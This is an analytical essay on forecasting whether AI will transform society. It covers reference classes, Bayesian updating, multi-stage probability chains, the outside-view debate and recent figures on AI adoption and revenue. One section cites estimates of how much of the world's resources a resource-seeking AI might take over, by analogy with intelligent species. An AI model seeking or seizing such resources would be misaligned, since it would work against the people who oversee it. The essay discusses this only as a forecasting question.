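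Readers can't always tell whether a forecaster has already made the correction. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking two questions, which for the publisher would be "What share of manuscripts would have impressed you more than this one?" and "What share of books sell more copies than you predict for it?" If both answers are about 5%, the prediction is as extreme as the impression and still needs correcting. If the answers are 5% and 20%, the publisher has already moved the prediction some way towards the average. Readers can ask much the same of anyone who publishes a forecast about AI.

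The other error is to start from the success rate for heralded technologies and then lower it because AI is hyped. The 20% rate already accounts for hype, since every technology in the class was hyped, including the successes. A further discount requires evidence that AI is more hyped than the rest of the class and that the more heavily hyped technologies in the class failed more often. If heavy hype surrounded 40% of the successes and 60% of the disappointments, the likelihood ratio would be 2/3, and the probability would fall from 20% to about 14%. If it surrounded half of each, the probability would stay at 20%.

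Belonging to a doubtful class justifies only one update, no matter how many people repeat the claim. Suppose someone gives a technology a 50% chance, then lowers it to 20% on learning that it belongs to the class. If they applied the same likelihood ratio of 1/4 again at each of the next four press releases, the probability would fall to about 0.1%, even though they had learned nothing new since the first update. Likewise, an encouraging result justifies only one update, even if enthusiasts quote it in five articles.

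### The limit on evidence about adoption

If good evidence concerns only whether people use the technology, and the forecaster counts it once, how much can it raise the probability of level 3?

Each level of impact normally includes the ones below it, so the probability of level 3 is a product:

P(level 3) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(level 3 given level 2)

With invented figures of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05, the product is 0.5%. Evidence that bears only on wide use can change only the first factor. That factor cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%. In general, such evidence can multiply the probability of level 3 by at most 1 / P(level 1), which is 2.5 here.

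| Probability of level 1 after the evidence | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 17.5% | 0.88% |
| 95% | 23.75% | 1.19% |
| 100% | 25% | 1.25% |

Bayes' rule gives the same limit. If the technology reaches level 3, wide use is certain. If it doesn't, wide use still has a probability of about 40%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 2.5, however many users there are. The limit is higher for a technology that seemed unlikely to catch on. With a P(level 1) of 0.1, wide use could raise the probability of level 3 tenfold.

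A technology could transform society with few users, for example if an AI did the work of scientists in a handful of laboratories. The limit still applies, because news of wide use does not make this kind of transformation more likely.

The more serious objection is that usage may be direct evidence about the higher levels. Use for different tasks in forty industries suggests the next electricity rather than a popular gadget, even if use by many people does not. Suppose that, among widely used technologies, this pattern is three times as common in those that go on to reach level 2. The odds of level 2 given level 1 then rise from 1:3 to 1:1, so the second factor becomes 0.5. With wide use certain, the probability of level 3 is 2.5%, twice the earlier limit. If the pattern is also twice as common in technologies that reach level 3 as in those that stop at level 2, the third factor rises from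 5% to about 9.5%, and the probability of level 3 rises to about 4.8%.

The 1.25% limit holds only while the evidence doesn't change the second and third factors. Anyone arguing for a higher figure has to say which feature of the usage data distinguishes transformative technologies from merely popular ones. Usage data can also lower those two factors, for example if most of the usage turns out to be trivial.

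### A published chain for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) built a longer chain of the same sort in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They call AGI transformative if it can do nearly all human work at or below the cost of human labor. This test is stricter than Karnofsky's clause about jobs but, like that clause, concerns only what systems can do.

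They give each step a probability on the condition that the earlier steps succeed. The steps include:

- algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic time and computing power: 60%
- a way for AGI to learn faster than humans: 40%
- a running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human: 16%
- a massive increase in the production of chips and power: 46%
- no war that delays the result beyond 2043: 70%

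These five probabilities multiply to about 1.2%. The remaining steps, including cheap and capable robots and no fatal delay from pandemics or depressions, lower the overall probability to 0.4%.

A good reason to list the steps is that the forecaster then has to look at each one. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each of these troubles is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge that chance poorly by intuition.

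Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid whether or not the events are independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities, so the simplest objection to their forecast, that one may not multiply the probabilities of events that depend on each other, does not apply. They agree that AI progress, running costs and chip production are closely linked, and they replied that their forecast for chips would be far below 46% if it were not conditional on the earlier successes. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the mistake of treating dependent events as independent with the Clark case, in which a paediatrician calculated the chance of two cot deaths in one family as if the deaths were independent.

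The better objection is that people set the conditional probabilities too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying a chain of such estimates gives systematically low answers. A forecaster who imagines that the first three steps have succeeded should revise more than a few technical assumptions, because those successes would suggest that the forecaster's whole picture of the field was too pessimistic. It is hard to make that revision while still believing the picture.

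Suppose the world is either slow, with a 40% chance of success at each of five steps, or fast, with a 90% chance at each, and a forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the world is slow. The first step then has a 50% chance of success. Using 50% for every step may look reasonable, and it gives a 3.1% chance that all five succeed. But each success makes the fast world more likely, so the correct probabilities are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77% and 83%. Their product is 12.6%, about four times the first estimate.

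We can't tell from the published numbers whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimates enough, but we can calculate how different estimates would change the result. Raising the 16% for running costs to 50% and leaving the rest alone gives about 1.2%. Raising the first four steps to 90%, 80%, 50% and 80% gives about 6.5%. Disagreeing about one obstacle therefore still leaves a low number, but someone who thinks AI will speed up its own development will disagree about several steps at once. Sanders suggested that the rate of self-improvement was his main disagreement with his critic Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and Christiano agreed.

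Christiano objected instead that the chain treats obstacles as necessary conditions, when they may be setbacks that progress elsewhere can make up for. For example, very good algorithms might need fewer chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above average by assuming that each must be above its own average, which gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%. The right answer is 50%, since a high value of one can make up for a low value of another.

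Sanders replied that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays the result beyond 2043, not the chance of peace, and he expects most wars would not cause such a delay. Defined this way, the step is necessary and the multiplication is valid. But the number is also very hard to judge, because it depends on how much time would be left before 2043 if everything else went well.

Suppose a project is due in 20 years and faces three possible setbacks, each with a 30% chance of adding five years. If it would otherwise take 18 years, a single setback makes it miss the deadline, so its chance of finishing on time is 0.7³, or 34%. If it would otherwise take 12 years, it can have one setback and still finish on time, and the chance rises to 78%. Sanders made the same point about slack. He expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come near the end of the period, so he gave disruptions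 more weight than someone who expects it early would. The 0.4% therefore depends heavily on a view about timing that isn't a step in the chain.

Believers can make the reverse mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If someone estimates a 5% chance for each of ten independent routes, the chance that at least one works comes to 40%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the chance that at least one works is 18%.

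How much these objections affect the three-level product depends on where its factors come from. If 0.25 is the measured share of widely used technologies that went on to reach level 2, it already accounts for any link between wide use and reaching level 2. If it is a guess, it may well be too low, as in any other chain.

### Late or never

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put transformative AGI at 0.4% by 2043 but at 41% by 2100. Sanders's offhand guess for 2053 was 3%. So only about a hundredth of the probability they assign to this century falls by 2043. People who quote "less than 1%" as a verdict that AI will never amount to much are misreading a discount for how soon it will arrive as a discount for whether it will arrive at all.

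The cleanest way to separate claims that came true late from those that never did is to replace the single realization rate with a rate for each date. Suppose there were 100 claims that a technology would have some effect within ten years. Twenty came true on time, 15 more in the following decade and 10 after that, and 55 never did. The realization rate is 20% at ten years, 35% at twenty and 45% with no deadline. All three are correct, and a forecaster should use the one that matches the claim's time frame.

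Someone could also discount twice by lowering the consultancy's 80% to 20% and then moving the date from 2035 to 2045 because technologies tend to be late. Late arrivals already count as failures in the 20%, so moving the date to 2045 should raise the probability to 35%. Mullins's 35% would not exactly match the chance of meeting a deadline either, since his rule counts a slightly late event as a success and a very early one as a failure.

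Current opinion is a poor basis for a timing discount, because a forecaster who followed it would have reversed the discount twice in little more than a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short forecasts spread through the field after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Opinion swung back toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025, and in early 2026 many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI. By the same account, AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period.

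A missed deadline is still evidence against eventual success. In the example, 80 of the 100 technologies had not delivered after ten years, and 25 of those 80 eventually did. Missing the date lowers the chance of eventual success from 45% to about 31%, and the chance of success within the next decade is about 19%.

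## Which past cases AI should be compared with

The share of heralded technologies that delivered what was promised is useful only to a forecaster who has decided to compare AI with them. AI is also a computing technology, a research goal pursued since 1956, a possible successor to electricity and, in some people's view, a new kind of intelligent being. All of these descriptions can be true at once, but the past cases that fit them turned out very differently, so the prior odds of transformative AI depend on which description the forecaster starts from.

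### The reference class problem

The *reference class problem*, as philosophers call it, arises when a single case belongs to several classes that have different rates, and none of the classes contains another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

A puzzle about a rodeo shows how an estimate can depend on the choice of comparison group. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three attendees were Canadian, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout who attended. The chance that he paid is 1% if we class him with all attendees, 90% with the former Boy Scouts and 67% with the Canadians.

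Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but the narrowest class here contains only Alfred. Roth and Tolbert describe a trade-off between how closely the members of a class must resemble Alfred and how many there are to count.

The numbers in this puzzle are enough to settle the question. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. That person can only be Alfred. A forecaster who considered only one class would have missed this.

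Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises in some form for other interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency, including the one that treats it as a degree of belief. A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule therefore still needs a reference class to set the prior odds.

Roth and Tolbert show that choosing which cases to compare with is less of a problem for anyone who makes many predictions. If two models disagree about thousands of insurance customers, the insurer can check what happened to those customers and correct whichever model was wrong. A forecaster of AI's impact cannot run that test because they have only one case.

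### Heralded technologies, computing and earlier AI booms

The broadest class AI could be compared with is heralded technologies in general, of which perhaps a third to a half came into wide use. The class has many cases, and many of them come from lists that people wrote before the outcomes were known. But it groups AI with human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion, which resemble AI only in that someone expected a lot from them.

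Computing technologies are a closer match for AI, which runs on the same kind of hardware and benefits from the same falling costs. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts came true, but that rate is weak evidence about level 2 or level 3.

A forecaster can also compare claims about transformative AI only with earlier claims about AI. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), Ramani and Wang cite a review by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. The 27 that had resolved were all wrong. However, eight of the predictions came from Elon Musk, so they are hardly independent. The predictions also had deadlines, so some may have been wrong only about timing.

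AI as a whole has very few past cases to compare with. On Karnofsky's reading, only the boom of 1956–1973 involved high expectations of human-level machines. Freitas-Groff's small-sample estimator gives a success rate of 25% after that one failure, or 17% if the expert systems of the 1980s count as a second. Both figures come mostly from the estimator's built-in prior. One or two failed booms are too few to justify a large discount, but they give no reason for optimism.

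The review that Karnofsky relies on examines whether a careful observer could have seen through the early optimism. Its author guesses that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the main critic of the time, persuasive, but he is not confident. The review also found that many experts grew more cautious after the early forecasts failed, so anyone who expects current forecasts to fail in the same way has to explain why the field became optimistic again.

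### General-purpose technologies

Ramani and Wang compare AI with technologies that did change the world, including the mechanisation of agriculture, steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. Even with all of these, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. They conclude that expecting AI to have a hugely different effect requires strong evidence. They still expect it to raise productivity and change habits as the internet did, which would be level 2.

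They attribute the slow growth to the parts of an economy that do not improve, which hold back the rest. In their example, an economy produces think pieces and buildings, and AI speeds up only the writing. Suppose each unit of output takes half a day of writing and half a day of construction. If writing becomes 100 times faster, a unit takes 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 days, and the economy can produce about 1.98 times as much, just under the doubling that instant writing would allow.

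The same applies to research. If AI summarises papers but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how fast research can go. Ramani and Wang cite economists who found that automating most of the steps in producing ideas affects growth very differently from automating all of them. They also mention the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that railways added little to growth because they were only somewhat better than canals and roads.

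The argument's weakness is its threshold of more than 3% growth. Ramani and Wang concede that growth was once much closer to zero. The industrial revolution raised it to a few per cent, so even that change does not meet the threshold. But level 3 means a change as large as the industrial revolution. If none of the six technologies reached level 3, the small-sample estimator gives 0.5/7, or about 7%. If the steam engine did, it gives 1.5/7, or 21%. Both estimates are rough, because the six technologies are examples from an essay rather than a complete list, and national growth figures reflect all the technologies in use at the time.

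Economists also call a technology general-purpose only once it has spread through many industries, so the class excludes technologies that failed to spread. The share of the class that reached level 3 is therefore the probability of level 3 *given* level 2. Using it as the probability that AI will reach level 3 assumes that AI will reach level 2.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor chose a similar class in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis that a long causal chain separates better AI from effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when developers build it. They argue that many limits on AI's power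 lie outside the software, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

They argue that past general-purpose technologies took decades to be adopted because organisations and institutions had to change how they worked, and they expect the same of AI even if it starts to improve itself. They also point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would look like in 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. Wise found the same contrast in American predictions from before 1940.

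*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, largely grants that adoption will be slow, and that they are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and does not show what kind of technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself, so electricity may be the wrong comparison.

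The reply uses the history of chess instead. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match by only 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov then argued that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but according to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. This history is a good warning against treating current human advantages as permanent. But it is a limited reference class, because chess is one game with fixed rules and computers that win at it did not transform the economy.

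The reply also argues that reasoning from continuity, taken to its limit, implies that no change can ever be larger than all earlier ones. A base rate doesn't imply this, since even the 0-in-6 record gives a 7% chance. The objection applies to anyone who treats a record without successes as proof that success is impossible.

Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. AI could spread as slowly as electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and still change society as much as the industrial revolution did, as the reply argues. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis supports a large discount for claims about the next decade, but they decline to forecast further ahead, so it gives little guidance on whether AI will ever reach level 3.

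### Ambitious research goals

Another way to get a prior is to ignore what AI can do and consider only how long people have tried to build it. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and called the results "semi-informative priors". According to Karnofsky, Davidson put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The range for 2036 was 1–18%.

The model, as Epoch AI explains it, treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Years of failure lower the estimate of that chance. In a simple version, if *f* is the chance of success that a forecaster would have given the first year, then after *n* years of failure:

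chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

If the start date is 1956, *n* is 64 in 2020 and *m* is 16 for the years to 2036. If *f* is 1/2, which is Laplace's rule of succession, the chance is 16/81, or about 20%. If *f* is 1/100, it is about 9%, and if *f* is 1/1,000, about 1.5%. The 64 years of failure matter less than the initial guess, *f*, which past cases can inform. Davidson rejects Laplace's rule and chooses his inputs using common sense and relevant reference classes, such as other ambitious research goals.

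Besides the first-year chance, the forecaster has to choose a start date, how quickly failures should lower the estimate, and what to count as a trial. If the forecaster counts research hours or computing power instead of years, the coming decades account for a large share of all the effort made by the end of them. Karnofsky notes that this is true even if the effort began with civilisation 10,000 years ago.

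The approach is a good answer to the argument that AI will go on failing because it has failed for decades, since a few decades is a short time for a hard research goal. But the 8% is out of date. If years are the right thing to count and *f* is 1/100, another six years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 9% to under 6%. The 8% is also only the chance that AGI will exist by 2036.

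### Changes in the growth rate

Since level 3 is partly about economic growth, a forecaster could count how often growth has changed. It has changed twice in about 100 centuries, with farming and then with industry, which is a rate of roughly 2% a century.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which Karnofsky summarises, treats the same history as a trend. Growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, and extending that acceleration implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson, in a separate report, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. The same class of events therefore supports either 2% a century or a dramatic change within a few decades, depending on whether one assumes such changes come at a steady rate or ever faster.

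The main evidence against continued acceleration is that growth has been fairly steady for about 200 years. Karnofsky suggests this could be a "blip" that ends when technology restores the feedback loop behind the earlier acceleration. He does not put too much weight on the projection, and he is especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier because growth is not speeding up today.

The economist Robin Hanson goes back further. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, quotes his figures:

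- animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years
- the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years
- the number of farmers doubled every 860 years
- the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years

Hanson extrapolated from these that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next mode of growth. The quoted figures do not quite support this. Each mode was between about 57 and 267 times faster than the one before, and dividing 15 years by those numbers gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. The larger worry is that the series starts with the size of brains and ends with the size of an economy, so its four entries do not all measure the same quantity.

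### Intelligent species and powerful organisations

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared, a class of cases that includes no technologies. Many arguments about the dangers of AI rely on the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources, and if that is true, it should have been true of animals.

He estimates that such a species takes over a weighted average of about 6% of resources within fifty years, or within the equivalent period after adjusting for the greater speed of AI. He estimates that governments and corporations, which are in a sense more intelligent than any individual, control 20%.

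The species figure depends on which species the forecaster counts alongside humans, the only case with a large effect. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has caused an extinction, so averaging over the eight great ape species gives about 6%. Averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

He measures how much of the world an AI might control and treats extinction as a separate question. Neither is the same as level 3, although an AI that controlled a fifth of the world's resources would surely reach that level. People also design AI, whereas apes did not design humans.

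| Class | Record or estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heralded technologies | A third to a half | Wide use (level 1) |
| Computing forecasts of 1967 | About 80% | Arrival and use (level 1 or lower) |
| Predictions about self-driving cars | 0 of 27 | Success as predicted, usually by a date |
| Earlier AI booms | 0 of 1, or 0 of 2 | Arrival of the announced machines |
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 6, or 1 of 6 | Level 3 given level 2 |
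| Ambitious research goals | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | Existence of AGI |
| Changes in the growth rate | About 2% a century, or explosive growth by 2043–2065 | Level 3 from any cause |
| More intelligent species | About 6% within fifty years | Share of resources taken |
| Governments and corporations | 20% | Share of resources controlled |

### The dispute over the outside view

With so many classes available, people can choose the one that suits them. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this "reference class tennis". His article answers a commenter who had grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. By contrast, Hanson's class of growth modes implies that an enormous acceleration is quite possible. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and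 with the change from evolution to human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Yudkowsky objects most to using a reference class to end the discussion. Hanson had told readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception, and Yudkowsky asks what evidence justifies dismissing such reasons in advance. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. A forecaster can ignore a student's plans in this case because there are many past essays, and they resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. The four changes in the speed of growth over half a billion years are far fewer and less alike, so such experiments do not show that a forecaster should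 ignore everything about AI except its reference class.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had discussed the details of AI at great length and had never tried to end the conversation. He thought outside and inside views differ by degree. Outside views use surface features of known value, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted to examine how well concepts such as "self-improving" had worked for people who relied on them before.

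Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about AI. This is a good test, but it weakens the case for his own reference class as much as for Hanson's, because we can learn very little about software from the fact that life began on Earth.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but doesn't think it rules out using reference classes. A reference class is a starting point for a forecast, and some classes are more plausible than others. Comparing them also shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. By his figures, for example, people should worry more about AI the more weight they give to what humans did to other animals.

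Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" is part of the trouble and proposes that people stop using it. He lists eight things people mean by it, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The evidence for the method comes from forecasts that did use one, and he complains that the other practices get undeserved credit for it. He would call a comparison with few cases and weak similarities an *analogy*. By that standard, the comparisons with the growth modes and the intelligent species are analogies.

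The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that this is a linguistic solution to a disagreement about method, and that critics who think people rely too heavily on outside views can say so directly. He thinks most intellectuals use statistical reasoning too little, and that those who give it up may fall back on worse reasoning about causes. He answered the tennis objection by pointing out that forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments could always choose among many reference classes, yet this freedom does not seem to have been a huge problem. Garfinkel grants that it may be a much bigger problem elsewhere. The tournament questions were mostly about politics over a few years, where the choice of class probably matters less than for AI.

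Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes themselves, and he and Garfinkel agreed on most of the substance. Whatever the method is called, a forecaster who says "the outside view is 5%" should be able to name the cases behind that figure and say how many there are.

### Combining several classes

Suppose a forecaster finds three reference classes equally plausible, with rates of 5%, 14% and 40% for the same event, and has evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. These numbers are only illustrative. The forecaster could average the rates and then update on the evidence. The average is 19.7%, or odds of about 0.245. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 2.45, which is a probability of 71%.

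The other procedure is to update each rate and then average the results. The three rates become 34%, 62% and 87%, which average 61%. The two procedures give answers ten percentage points apart, even though they use the same evidence and starting rates.

If the classes are rival estimates of one rate, 71% is correct. The evidence tells the forecaster something about the technology, and it also tells the forecaster which class was the better guide. Suppose the evidence appears in 50% of successes and 5% of disappointments. The probability of seeing it at all is then:

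- 7.25% if the true rate is 5% (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05)
- 11.3% if the true rate is 14%
- 23% if the true rate is 40%

Someone who sees the evidence should therefore lean towards the 40% class. The weights change from a third each to 17%, 27% and 55%, which makes the weighted average of the updated rates (34%, 62% and 87%) 71%. A plain average of the updated rates would keep the weights at a third each, as if the evidence had no bearing on which class was right.

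Freitas-Groff also reports geometric means of the odds, calculated by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. For the three rates here, that gives a prior of 15% and, after the evidence, 64%, whether the averaging or the updating is done first. People often use this method to combine the opinions of several forecasters, but it does not suit rival hypotheses about one rate, because a single very low rate can greatly lower the result even if the forecaster gives it little weight. For the resources that intelligent species take over, Freitas-Groff's ordinary average is about 6% and his geometric mean is 0.014%, over 400 times lower.

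Rates also have to refer to the same event by the same date before they can be averaged. Davidson's 8% for AGI, Freitas-Groff's 20% share of resources and a 45% rate for wide use do not, so the forecaster has to convert them first. If AGI has an 8% chance of existing by 2036 and, if it exists, a 25% chance of transforming society by then, it adds 2 percentage points to the probability of level 3.

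The same evidence may also be stronger in one class than in another. Fast adoption might be ten times as common among successful consumer gadgets as among failed ones, but only twice as common among general-purpose technologies that reached level 3 as among those that did not. The forecaster should then use a separate likelihood ratio for each class and adjust the weight on each class by how probable the evidence was in it.

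Averaging overlapping classes counts some cases twice. Computing technologies, for example, are part of the class of heralded technologies. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to largely redundant estimates for this reason. When one class is nested inside another, it is usually better to use the narrower one if it has enough cases, and to move its rate towards that of the broader one if it does not.

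### What makes one class better than another

A reference class is more trustworthy if someone chose its cases before the outcomes were known, as with Gartner's lists and the 1967 forecasts. Hanson's growth modes are less trustworthy by this standard, because people identified them only after growth had changed, and nobody kept a list of developments that might have changed it but did not.

A reference class also needs enough cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier asked for at least 20 to 30, and only the class of heralded technologies and the class of dated forecasts have that many. In a class of two or six cases, counting one event differently can triple the rate, as happens with the steam engine.

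Finally, what causes the impact in the past cases should be similar to what would cause it with AI. Heralded technologies are the weakest comparison on this criterion, because being heralded does not make a technology work. General-purpose technologies are a much better one, because they spread through an economy by the same slow changes in firms that AI will require. The growth modes are relevant only if AI changes how quickly people or machines produce new ideas.

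No class does well on all three counts, but a forecaster can use different classes for different parts of the question. The large classes with cases chosen in advance can provide the probability that AI will be widely used. If AI does change many industries, general-purpose technologies are a reasonable guide to whether it will also change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

For the move from level 2 to level 3, the choice between general-purpose technologies and growth modes depends mainly on whether AI will automate every essential step of research and production or leave some to people. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation a 20% chance and thinks level 3 would follow half the time. If some steps are left to people, the forecaster uses the 7% rate for general-purpose technologies. The chance of level 3 given level 2 is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 16%. A forecaster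 who gives full automation a 60% chance and uses the same two rates gets about 33%.

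## What usage and revenue add

People who reject the sceptical argument usually point out that AI already has users and revenue. This is a good reply only if the technologies that later disappointed had little of either at the same age. Checking that requires usage and revenue figures for those technologies, which are much harder to find than the figures for AI.

### The test for distinguishing evidence

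The likelihood ratio here is the share of later successes that had such usage, divided by the share of later disappointments that had it. Suppose, in an invented example, that 8 of 10 heralded technologies that succeeded had usage like AI's four years after launch, as did 1 of 20 that disappointed. Plain division gives 80% / 5%, or 16. The small-sample estimator adds 0.5 to the number with such usage and 1 to the total in each group, which gives 8.5/11 and 1.5/21, or 77% and 7%. Their ratio is about 11, which would raise a probability of 40% to 88%.

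The ratio depends heavily on how many of the disappointments had many users. It is 11 with one, but would drop to 6.5 with two and rise to about 32 with none. Records of disappointments are poor, so this count is also the number a researcher is most likely to get wrong.

The researcher must also decide what "usage like AI's" means. Suppose the threshold is a billion weekly users after four years, and none of the 30 technologies reached it. The estimator then gives 0.5/11 for the successes and 0.5/21 for the disappointments. The ratio is 1.9, entirely because the two groups differ in size. A record-breaking number can therefore be weak evidence, because there are no past cases from which to judge what tends to follow it. A lower threshold, such as tens of millions of regular users and a rising total, is more informative if some past technologies reached it.

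Technologies need to be compared at the same age because nearly every level 1 success eventually has many users. Comparing AI with the final popularity of past technologies would only restate the definition of success. Age is usually counted from the first mass-market product, which for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is ChatGPT, launched in November 2022. Counting from the beginning of AI research in 1956 would make AI's adoption look very slow, but the computer and the internet also had long histories before the public could use them.

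### People and firms that use AI

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive, and more than 100 million people pay for it. Both figures come from OpenAI, which gave the number of paying users at a press briefing on December 2, 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

ChatGPT's user growth has slowed. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, tabulates OpenAI's announcements since 2023. Weekly users rose eightfold in about two years, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, but only by half in the following year. ChatGPT also approached one billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which cites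 the news site The Information.

Official figures for AI use by firms are lower and more reliable. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July the share was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

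The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so figures in this series from before and after that date are not directly comparable. It used to ask about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in "any of its business functions". The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17% when the wording changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that firms began reporting uses in marketing, finance and administration that the old question had missed. About seven points of a quoted rise from 10% to 22% therefore come from the rewording rather than from growth in AI use.

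*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Firms' answers implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months, and it roughly did. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched that. So far, firms' forecasts of their own AI use have been much more accurate than forecasts by people who herald technologies usually are.

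### Revenue

AI companies usually report a *run rate*, also called annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue that year was $4.59 billion, as Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports from the company's filing for its stock market listing.

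Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This figure also comes from the company, but in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where false statements carry legal penalties. The filings also show that ordinary revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

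The evidence on OpenAI's revenue is worse. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave annualized revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. In late September 2026, media reports put the figure at about $70 billion. About two weeks later, the Financial Times put it at close to $50 billion, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

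The missing $20 billion has two possible explanations. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says that investors took an August figure of $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about, which gives the $68 billion CNBC had reported. But an unnamed person told CNBC that the $68 billion counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Either way, the two companies' run rates are not measured alike, so adding them would be unwise.

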